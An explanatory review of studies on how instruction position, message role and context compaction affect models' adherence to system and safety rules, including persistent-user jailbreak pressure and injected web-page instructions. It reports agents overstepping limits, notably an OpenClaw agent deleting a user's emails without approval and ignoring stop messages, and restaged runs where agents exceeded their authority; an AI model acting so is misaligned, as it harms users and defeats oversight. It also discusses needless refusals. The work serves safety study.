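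Avoiding a word is much easier than recognising a dangerous action, though. The forbidden word is visible in the text the model writes, but the model has to work out that a clean-up command will delete the owner's files. The marker applies to every function, so the agent gets constant practice at following it, whereas a rule about deletion might not matter until the third hour. Adding the marker also doesn't interfere with the task, but a safety rule usually becomes relevant just when breaking it would be the easiest way to finish.

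The consequences of a failure differ too. Two-thirds of the sessions that had the rule in their configuration file (756 of 1,150) included at least one function without the comment, a failure rate that would be intolerable for a rule about deletions. McMillan warns against applying these rates to other instructions. Even a much higher average rate of compliance may not be enough for safety. If an agent follows a rule 99% of the time, and each occasion is independent, it has only a 37% chance of following the rule on 100 occasions in a row.

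A closer substitute would be a harmless prohibition that training doesn't already cover and that the task tempts the agent to break. For example, a configuration file could forbid changes to one ordinary folder when the quickest way to fix a bug is to edit a file there. Researchers could run sessions without the rule to measure how often agents edit the folder. They could then move the rule within the file to test whether position weakens it, and add neutral text before the bug appears to test whether length does.

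## System prompts and later text that conflicts with them

A later message may contradict a rule in the system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between instruction following, which is whether a model does what an instruction says, and instruction hierarchy, which determines the instruction that prevails when two sources of different priority conflict.

A simple test is to put a rule in the system prompt, contradict it in the user's message and count how often the model follows each one. The results are hard to interpret because the system prompt both comes first and carries more authority. If the model follows the user's message, it may favour recent text, or it may give the system prompt too little authority. If it follows the system prompt, the cause could be either that prompt's authority or a primacy effect.

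### Separating position from authority

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separates the two by putting the same short note in three places. The note claims that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is right, and it stands in one of these positions:

- at the end of the system message
- at the top of the user's message, before the question
- in the user's message, after the answer options

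The system note and the early user note have different roles (the markers that identify text as coming from the system, the user or a tool) but are at nearly the same position in the input. The early and late user notes have the same role but different positions. Comparing only the system note with the late user note would change both role and position.

Ni ran the experiment in October 2026 on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, with 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. Without a note, the model got about 1% of them wrong. A bare note only named an answer, while an argued note added a persuasive but false explanation.

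| Place of the note | Errors with a bare note | Errors with an argued note |
|---|---|---|
| System message | 11% | 62% |
| User's message, before the question | 14% | 67% |
| User's message, after the options | 22% | 40% |

Changing the role while keeping the position made a difference of 3.4 points for the bare note and 5.6 for the argued one, and both notes had slightly less influence in the system message. Position mattered more. The bare note did the most harm when it came just before the model's answer, and the argued note when it came before the question.

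A study without the early user note would have produced badly misleading results about the effect of authority. It would have found the user's message twice as influential as the system message with bare notes, but the system message about one and a half times as influential as the user's with argued notes.

Ni doesn't explain why an argument works better early. The causal mask may be part of the reason, because it lets an argument affect how the model processes the question and options only if the argument comes before them. A bare note contains little that could affect that processing, so its recency may matter more.

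The result for arguments looks solid. With an independently written prompt, the error rate was 59% when the argued note was in the system message and 37% when it came after the options. The result for bare notes is weaker, since the same rewrite shrank the difference, leaving error rates of 13% and 15%. The notes gave advice about facts, so a model could ignore them without breaking a rule.

Text can also influence a model more when it appears to come from an authority. Attributing the note to the session's organiser or a professor, instead of another participant, added roughly 10 points to the error rate for bare notes and 25 for argued ones. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes similar earlier findings, in which models obeyed system instructions weakly but responded strongly to language that suggested expertise or authority.

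### Moving rules that nothing contradicts

*Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) compared putting a block of rules in the system prompt with putting it in the user's turn. The rules came before the task (writing a short essay) in both versions, so the change affected their role much more than their position. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's turn raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

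The smallest of these differences may not be real. Each rate combines 160 checks from each of 80 essays, and checks on the same essay aren't independent, so the rates are less certain than the number of checks suggests. Gemini's loss may also have an unusual cause. With 40 or more rules in some formats, its responses often contained fragments of internal rule-checking and no essay. Still, the results don't support the general belief that models follow rules better when the rules are in the system prompt.

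*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether an agent would follow an instruction to check files by opening each one individually when it also had a tool that could check them all in one batch. In 192 sessions, compliance ranged from 26% when the instruction was in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated it. The content of the instruction explained 35.8% of the variance in compliance, and its position explained 8.9%.

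That ratio depends on which wordings and positions Shin chose. The wordings ranged from a plain request to check the files, which doesn't specify a method, to an explicit ban on batch reading. The positions also differed in more than how early or late they came. Tool descriptions usually come near the start of the input, so their low score isn't evidence of recency, and repetition adds a second copy as well as a second position. In another of Shin's experiments, removing the batch tool, and with it the shortcut, raised compliance from 0% to 75%.

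### Conflicts inside one message

Putting both instructions in a single user message removes any difference in role. He, Zhang and colleagues (November 2025) did this in *ConInstruct* with 100 detailed writing requests. They added a constraint that contradicted one already in the request, such as asking for at least ten sentences in an email that was supposed to have exactly five. For conflicts about content, keywords and phrases, they put the new constraint either before or after the original. Models followed each constraint more often when it came later. GPT-4o judged which constraint each response satisfied, and it agreed with human annotators in 90 of the 100 cases they checked.

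A much larger experiment, *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026), found the opposite. It tested 14 open models from three families, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Qwen models ran with thinking on and off, which made 26 configurations. The instructions were single lines that no response could satisfy together, such as two naming styles for the same data, and a program scored the answers. When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, the models in every configuration followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time.

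The task's position may explain part of this disagreement. In ConInstruct, the request usually opens with the task and the constraints follow, while Laddha and colleagues put both lines before the task. In a separate comparison across several messages, they found that Qwen 3 models followed the later line 17 to 29 points less often when both lines preceded the task than when the task came first or between them. They suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. Task position is probably not the only relevant difference, because the two studies also used different models, and ConInstruct's requests were longer and contained many other constraints.

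When Laddha and colleagues put the two lines in separate messages, the first line's share fell by 20 to 61 points, and models followed the later message most of the time in 16 of the 26 configurations. This result is more relevant to system prompts, because a system prompt and a user's request are always separate messages.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to make models prioritize instructions by their source instead of their position in the context. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search. The researchers trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and ignore the rest, as *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) explains.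 OpenAI later added a developer message, ranked between system and user messages, for companies that build on its models.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from role i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

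Suppose the system message forbids deletions without approval. If the user asks for a list of old folders, the model can follow both instructions, so it should provide the list. If a web page then tells the model to delete those folders immediately, the model can't follow all the instructions, so it should ignore the web page. The definition doesn't consider when each instruction appears, and it doesn't determine what to do when two messages from the same user conflict.

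The training tasks pair a higher-ranked instruction with a program that checks whether a response obeys it. A second model writes a conflicting lower-ranked message, tries it on the model in training and revises it to make it more effective. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that pass the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

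Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 84% to 95% in conflicts between system and user instructions, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer instructions. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, which is direct evidence that this training can make safety prompts more effective. The model did slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

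A model could still score highly by learning to favour early text instead of the system role, since higher-ranked messages normally come first. According to Laddha and colleagues, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) that trained models can separate roles partly by closeness to the start of the input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that position had more influence than role markers on whether a model internally treated text as system text. Such a shortcut would protect an ordinary system prompt, but might fail when an operator adds a new system message halfway through a session.

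### Whether the ranking holds against later text

Laddha and colleagues provide the best measurement of this so far, because they also tested conflicts in which neither instruction came from the operator. Those conflicts show how much a model favours later text in general. The table gives the range across configurations, as a share of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

| Model family | Later line won, with neither from the operator | Operator's line won when it came first |
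|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

gpt-oss-120b followed an early line over conflicting later text about 49% of the time when the early line came from another source, and 76% of the time when it came from the operator. Early position doesn't explain this gap of about 27 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 21 points. Every Qwen 3 configuration followed the operator's line less often than other early lines.

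OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above the user's, which fits this result. But the families also differ in their chat formats and other training, so the comparison doesn't prove that training on priority caused the difference. The percentages leave out replies that acted on none of the instructions. With those included, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's line 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b only 35%.

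A more direct test of role is to send the operator's text as a labelled user message, with the same words in the same order. When the operator's line came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time if it was sent as a developer message and 54% to 63% of the time if it was sent as a user message. The role itself clearly affected how often these models followed the line.

When the operator's line came first and the task involved calling a tool or writing a file, the result reversed. All 26 configurations followed the line less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 points. This may have more to do with tools than with authority. The chat formats put tool definitions in the system or developer message, so the line was next to them there but came after them in the user message. No configuration showed the drop in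 formatting tasks, which offered no such tools.

These were one-line instructions in artificial scenarios. When Laddha and colleagues embedded them in realistic text, including an operator prompt of about 200 words, the rate at which gpt-oss followed the operator's early line fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. A product built on these models could therefore have weaker protection than the table suggests.

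Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of opposing constraints, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. With no conflict, every model followed the constraints at least 94% of the time. With the system and user in conflict, compliance with the system ranged from 10% to 96%. To separate authority from order, they calculated

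authority effect = share following the system instruction − share following the first instruction when both are in one user message.

The effect was +45 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B and +20 for gpt-oss-20b, but −29 for Llama-3.1-8B. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call models with negative scores "anti-hierarchy", but the comparison doesn't justify that label because it changes the message boundary as well as the role. Laddha and colleagues found that putting two lines in separate messages weakened the first one even when neither was in the system prompt. This weakening could account for some or all of Llama's negative score, and could also mean that Gemma's positive score is too low. A cleaner control would put the two constraints in separate user messages.

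Both studies mostly tested harmless conflicts about formats, tools and style, because a program can score them. Safety training may make a model follow a system rule against dangerous actions more reliably than a rule about JSON. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to safety-critical conflicts.

### When the later instruction should win

To measure the effect of recency, Laddha and colleagues moved the operator's line from before the opposing instruction to after it, without changing its role. This raised the operator's share by 12 points in gpt-oss-120b, 20 points in gpt-oss-20b and between 20 and 48 points in Qwen 3. Recency therefore helps even in models trained to rank instructions, but in gpt-oss an instruction's source can outweigh its recency. In Qwen 3, moving the operator's line to the end gave it a majority in only 3 of 10 configurations. Qwen 3.5's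 chat format doesn't allow a late system message.

This preference for later text is sometimes what users want. If someone asks for a report in French and then asks for Spanish instead, both messages have the same rank, and the second should replace the first.

But later text in the input may reflect an older decision. For example, an agent may load a note from an earlier session after the user has made today's request. The user's request should usually prevail because it is newer, even though the note appears later in the input. A model that always prioritized later text would follow the note instead.

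Making models resist late text in general would also block useful corrections. Ni tested this on harder questions, which Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time. When the model's first answer was wrong and was left out of the conversation, it answered correctly 80% of the time after a bare note naming the correct option, compared with 21% without a note. With its original reasoning and answer in the conversation, it answered correctly only 23% of the time after the note. Including the original reasoning also protected correct answers, reducing errors after a misleading bare note from 28% to 2%.

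A model that can't tell whether a later instruction is a correction could ask, but models seldom do. He and colleagues found that when a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them 45% of the time. In Laddha and colleagues' experiment, at most 3% of replies to a conflicting pair mentioned the conflict or hedged. When a prompt told GPT-4o to look for conflicts, it asked for clarification on 96% of the conflicting requests, but also on 40% of the requests without a conflict. That many needless questions would be irritating in an email-writing tool, but more tolerable in an agent about to delete a folder.

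## ChatGPT's safety behaviour in long conversations

A model's safety behaviour can also weaken in a long conversation where no message contradicts the system prompt. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI published the post in August 2025, on the day that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, filed a wrongful-death lawsuit against the company. In the lawsuit, they claimed that ChatGPT had become his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025).

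OpenAI's statement is about trained behaviour, which has no position in the input, so it isn't evidence that a safety prompt lost influence over ChatGPT's answers. But the position of the user's earlier messages, including the one that mentioned suicide, could still affect how much they influence the answer.

### OpenAI's figures from 2025

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based the set on real situations and chose cases where models were likely to fail. The version of GPT-5 released on October 3 was safer in these conversations, and its safety held up better as they grew longer.

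Other results from that month don't separate long conversations from short ones. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports smaller gains on two related tests, from 87.4% to 93.3% for self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for self-harm instructions. OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately hard tests don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement about what a good response is.

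These tests can't show how much harm length alone does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company's offline tests are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. A model that fails one may be continuing the pattern of those replies, and it might fail just as often in a much shorter conversation with the same replies.

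### A 50% improvement without a baseline

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further improvements in safe-response performance in long single conversations, of 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 16% in cases of harm to others. The post doesn't give the rates before or after the change.

Without a baseline, a relative gain doesn't tell us how often the model is safe. If r₀ is the share of safe responses before the change and r₁ the share after it, then

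relative gain = (r₁ − r₀) / r₀.

A 50% gain could be an increase from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a model at 30% would still fail most of the time. The 16% gain could belong to the safer category, since a rate that is already high has less room to rise.

The formula sets an upper limit on the starting rate, r₀, because the final rate, r₁, can't exceed 100%. A 50% gain means r₀ was at most 67%, and a 16% gain means it was at most 86%. But these limits assume that OpenAI meant a relative increase in safe responses. If it meant a 50% cut in unsafe ones, the safe rate might, for example, have risen only from 96% to 98%.

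A starting rate of 67% or less would be far below the 95% that OpenAI reported in October, so the May test was probably harder or measured something else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published ten days before the May post, gives absolute rates for a different test, in which a simulated user puts pressure on the model over a long conversation. In conversations about self-harm, 92.4% of GPT-5.3 Instant's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 91.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable on these tests.

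The system card's 91.3% is the share of individual messages that were safe, so the share of long conversations without a violation could be much lower. If each message independently had a 91.3% chance of being safe, only 40% of conversations with ten replies would have no violations. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would raise that share, but the published figure doesn't show by how much.

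### Safety summaries

In the May post, OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. They address risk that spans separate conversations. If someone mentions suicidal intent in one chat and starts another the next day, the new input doesn't contain the earlier message, so rearranging that input couldn't help. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

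Across separate conversations, safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm, again with no baselines given. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about someone's intentions could distort later answers, and an average doesn't show how often that happens. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

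Researchers could also use safety summaries to diagnose failures within one conversation, by adding a summary while leaving the original messages in the input. If the model then answered more safely, the information must have been available before but had too little influence on its answer.

### Four explanations for unsafe late replies

OpenAI's statements fit at least four explanations:

- **Distance.** The user's early messages have less influence because they are now far from the end of the input.
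- **Accumulated agreement.** The model has gone along with the user many times and continues to do so.
- **Gradual change of topic.** Each message is a small step from the one before, so none looks like a new kind of request.
- **A missed connection.** The model doesn't relate an early warning sign to a later request that looks harmless by itself.

Only distance is a position effect by definition, because moving the same text would change the answer. Agreement and topic change depend on what the messages contain. A missed connection could be partly a position effect if the model misses the warning sign because of where it appears, but the model might also detect the sign and fail to infer why it matters.

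A model can miss a connection between messages without any change in its behaviour. An ordinary question about medicines may need a cautious answer only because of something the user wrote an hour earlier, and a model that misses this will answer as it would in a new chat. The May 2026 post mainly describes this problem, whereas in the hotline example from August 2025, the model recognises the risk at first but later gives an unsafe answer.

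### Persistent users

Three studies from 2026 suggest that distance isn't the main cause of unsafe replies when a user keeps pushing for them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and the moderation model Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

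Averaged over the six combinations of model and request, the share of safe replies fell by about 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, but by only 19 points over the next 45 replies. Six replies normally take up little of a context window, so distance probably doesn't explain the early fall.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models' resistance weakened, either. Suppose a model has a constant 12.5% chance of switching to unsafe replies at each new reply and never switches back. Starting from the average of 96%, the safe share would drop to 49% by the sixth reply, as it did in the experiment. But the same rate would leave almost no safe replies by the fifty-first, when about 30% were still safe in the experiment. Some conversations may have been less likely to turn unsafe than others, or the models may sometimes have returned to safe replies. Salmani and Lewis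 recommend that evaluations consider the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery after partial compliance, which would help to show whether resistance weakens.

As the conversations continued, the models' replies became less safe, while Llama Guard generally labelled more of the simulated user's messages as safe. Harsher messages therefore don't explain the later decline, although a mildly worded follow-up can still pursue the original aim. Earlier concessions may have made further ones more likely, but Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of length, repetition and earlier concessions.

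The kind of pressure matters too. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng (2026) tested three leading models in simulated mental-health conversations. The models crossed a safety boundary after 9.21 turns on average when the pressure followed a fixed progression, and after 4.64 when it adapted to their answers. Neither turn count nor distance can explain why adaptive pressure worked about twice as fast. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 within three turns, too soon for distance to explain much.

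### An experiment to separate the explanations

A cleaner test would start from one conversation and change one feature at a time, keeping the final request the same in every version. For example, the conversation could have 60 turns, with a warning sign in the third and an ambiguous request in the last.

| Change to the conversation | Explanation tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
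| Move the warning sign to turn 30 or turn 58, keeping the total length | Distance | The answer depends on where the sign stands |
| Replace the model's agreeable replies with careful ones of equal length | Accumulated agreement | The final answer becomes safer |
| Replace the gradual steps toward the request with unrelated talk of equal length | Gradual change of topic | The final answer becomes safer |
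| Ask the model, before it answers, whether anything said earlier affects the request | A missed connection | The model names the sign and then answers safely |

Replacing the gradual steps would also remove any concessions the model made along the way, so researchers would need to test these two changes separately and together. They would need a version without the warning sign too, because otherwise a model that refuses the request from everyone would appear to have connected the request to the warning sign.

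Moving the sign of distress can change its meaning. Distress expressed two messages ago may deserve more weight than distress from fifty messages ago, especially if the person has since said that they feel better. OpenAI consulted mental-health experts about how long a model should take earlier signs into account. Clinicians could judge what a good answer would be in each version, so that reasonable differences between answers aren't counted as position bias.

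### Instructions over 200 turns

Models can retain early information through long conversations. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's code name or an order never to reveal a secret key. Each later message combined 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text with a request for a summary or an answer that depended on the original 12. GPT-4o retained all 12 through turn 142, when Ma and Liu stopped the test for lack of time. A DeepSeek model retained them for all 200 turns.

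This is good evidence that a long conversation doesn't inevitably erase early instructions, but weak evidence about how well the model recalls facts from much earlier in the conversation. GPT-4o often restated the important facts word for word in its answers, and those answers became part of the conversation. By turn 100, the model could copy the facts from turn 99 instead of finding them at the start. Removing the earlier summaries from the input, or asking about the 12 items only once at the end, would test recall over the full conversation.

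The repeated summaries could even have hidden that early messages had dropped out of the context window. Ma and Liu report that the whole conversation fit in the window, but they calculated this from about 500 tokens per turn. Messages of 400 to 800 words would usually take roughly 530 to 1,070 tokens, not counting the replies.

Their test also asked for the facts repeatedly, whereas a standing rule has to work without a reminder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long autonomous runs, and that training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't explain what it counts as remembering, so the cause could be position, length, competing text or compaction. But the improvement suggests that at least part of the problem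 isn't a fixed limit of the model's design.

### A safety prompt in a long input

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about missed connections, although it used single long inputs instead of conversations. The study tested 15 models on requests whose harmful aim was either explicit or implied by information spread across the input. When the aim was explicit, 100% of responses to short inputs and 95% of responses to 64,000-token inputs were safe. When it was implied, the rates were 56% and 42%. These rates are generous, because a response counted as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the worst of five scores.

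Longer inputs widened the gap between explicit and implied aims, but most of it was already there in short inputs. In GPT-oss-120b, the one model with published results on position, safety hardly changed when the relevant information moved between the start, middle and end of the input, though it was higher when the pieces were next to each other. Three models correctly inferred harmless aims from scattered information at least 95% of the time, so difficulty in finding and combining the information doesn't explain the gap.

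With inputs of 64,000 tokens, raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its rate of safe responses to implied aims from 12% to 63%. This suggests that the model often had the information but failed to consider its implications. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its newer GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when risk came from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

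Fu and colleagues then added a system prompt telling models to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. The table shows its effect on safety and on refusals of harmless but sensitive requests.

| Model | Safe responses, without → with the prompt | Harmless requests refused, without → with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
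| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

The safety prompt still increased safe responses when tens of thousands of tokens followed it. In the 64,000-token condition where GPT-oss-20b had done worst, its safe responses rose from 40% to 95% with the prompt, and GPT-4.1's rose from 13% to 67%. Fu and colleagues didn't test the prompt in other positions, which might have worked better or worse.

The effect on unnecessary refusals varied by model. GPT-4.1 made about 5 instead of 10 among 300 responses, a small improvement that could easily be chance. Unnecessary refusals by the other two models rose by much more than that. How much these increases matter depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one sensitive request in 100 were harmful, adding the prompt to GPT-5.2 would prevent about 21 unsafe responses in every 10,000 requests and cause about 1,100 more refusals of harmless ones. That might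 be acceptable if the unsafe responses could lead to deaths, but a needless refusal in a mental-health conversation can also do harm.

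## An agent that deleted emails after its conversation was summarised

A safety prompt can't influence a model once the software has stopped sending it to the model. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model run commands on its user's computer.

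In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked OpenClaw to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, but her real inbox was much bigger. Her screenshots show the agent running commands to trash old emails while she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over about three minutes. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

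Yue said the large inbox had triggered compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* presents this as established fact, but Yue was less certain. When another user suggested that instructions to be proactive might have caused the deletions, she replied that she had removed all such instructions she could find but might have missed something. "That's the part I haven't figured out yet", she wrote, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

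When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply doesn't show that the rule was in the agent's input during the deletions, because her question had just restated it.

Compaction doesn't readily explain the ignored stop messages either, because they were recent. The model may not have received them before it ran its next command, or it may have received them and carried on. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of the three messages in the screenshots was just that word.

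### What compaction removes

Two pages of OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026, *Compaction* and *Session management deep dive*, describe the process. Some details may have been different in February.

1. The software compares the length of the session with the model's context window, minus a reserve of at least 20,000 tokens by default. With a 200,000-token window, compaction would start at about 180,000.
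2. A model writes a summary of the older messages. By default, this is the same model that runs the agent.
3. The software saves the summary and leaves the most recent messages, about 20,000 tokens by default, as they were.
4. From the next turn, the model receives the summary and the recent messages instead of the whole conversation.

The full conversation stays on disk, and by default OpenClaw doesn't tell the user that compaction has happened.

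If the summary left out the rule, the agent broke it because the rule was no longer in its context, not because the model gave it too little weight. The test inbox couldn't have revealed this problem if it was too small to trigger compaction. Checking Yue's explanation would require reading the summary her agent was working from, which OpenClaw saves in the session's transcript.

### Restaging the inbox session

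Wang, Zhang and colleagues staged a similar session in August for their paper *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They gave gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to review them all and suggest deletions, but not to delete anything until told to. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the session once it passed 100,000. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. The deletion tool had no approval step of its own.

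The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When the first message after compaction restated the rule, the agent did so in 13 of 100.

These sessions weren't all independent, because Wang and colleagues ran 20 sessions up to compaction and then continued each one with five different phrases, such as "Keep going." The result before compaction is therefore zero out of 20 separate runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

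In their figures, the agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 continuations (8%) whose summaries kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) whose summaries did not. This supports Yue's explanation, although only five different summaries kept the rule.

The agent didn't always delete emails after the summary dropped the rule, perhaps because its original task was only to suggest deletions. In one session, however, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten.

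That may be one reason why restating the rule didn't prevent every deletion, since the restated rule would contradict a summary that described the task as deleting emails. In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

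### Removing a policy and putting it back

The inbox test never ran the agent for longer without compaction, so some deletions could have come from the longer session alone. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) kept the final request the same and changed only the history before it. Each session contained a policy, a series of harmless tasks, and then a request that the policy prohibited, such as sending an email outside the company. Seven models each did nine such tasks three times.

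No model violated the policy when it was in the input. After one compaction, the models violated it 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The average was 47% with no policy.

Chen then edited the summaries for GLM-5.1 and found that the model took the prohibited action 60% of the time when the summary left out the policy, but 0% of the time when the policy was restored to the same summary. The rate was also 0% with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length didn't cause these violations. That history is too short to show what would happen at 100,000 tokens, but the edited summaries are strong evidence that removing a policy can cause an agent to violate it.

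GLM-5.1's perfect score in the main test came largely from its good summaries. Chen showed this by having one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pair. The table gives the violation rates.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

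Averaged over the three agents, the violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. The choice of agent mattered less, with rates from 29% for Claude to 55% for DeepSeek when averaged over the three summarisers. Even so, when both agents worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude violated the policy about a third as often as DeepSeek. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that the summariser, and not the agent, drives the failure.

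The overall rate of 30% also depends on how short the summaries are. When Chen reduced the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the policy fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Products that allow longer summaries may lose fewer rules.

In a further test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the policy was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Violations didn't rise when the policy was in the system message, which the software kept in full. A rule in the system prompt can therefore survive compaction that removes the same rule from the conversation, where Yue had put hers.

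Violations rose much less for rules that match a model's training. They rose by 6 points for four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and by 50 points for five company-specific policies, such as a spending limit. A rule to wait for one user's approval before deleting ordinary emails is more like the company policies.

### Shorter input with and without the limits

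In Chen's main test, compaction shortened the input and sometimes also removed the policy. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated these effects by comparing summaries that kept the limits on an agent's authority with summaries that omitted them by design. They tested five models on four simulated tasks, such as restoring a failed cloud service, with 100 runs per condition. The agent could complete each task within its authority but also had the technical means to exceed it.

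Agents exceeded their authority in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits on that authority, but in 0% when they had the full history or a summary that kept the limits. Summarising the conversation was therefore harmless in these tasks as long as the summary included them.

The 87% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary compaction leads to harm, because Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits. They also chose the four tasks, out of ten, that had produced the most violations in an earlier experiment. The rate across all ten was 62%.

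Another of their experiments included a mailbox in which the agent could sort messages but needed permission to delete them. The published totals imply that, when deletion was possible, agents deleted messages in 31 of the 50 runs where the summary omitted the limits and in none of the 50 where the limits remained. But keeping the limits isn't always enough. The totals also show that, in a task about recovering research material, agents exceeded their authority in 28 of 50 runs with the limits still in the input.

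### Which instructions summaries lose

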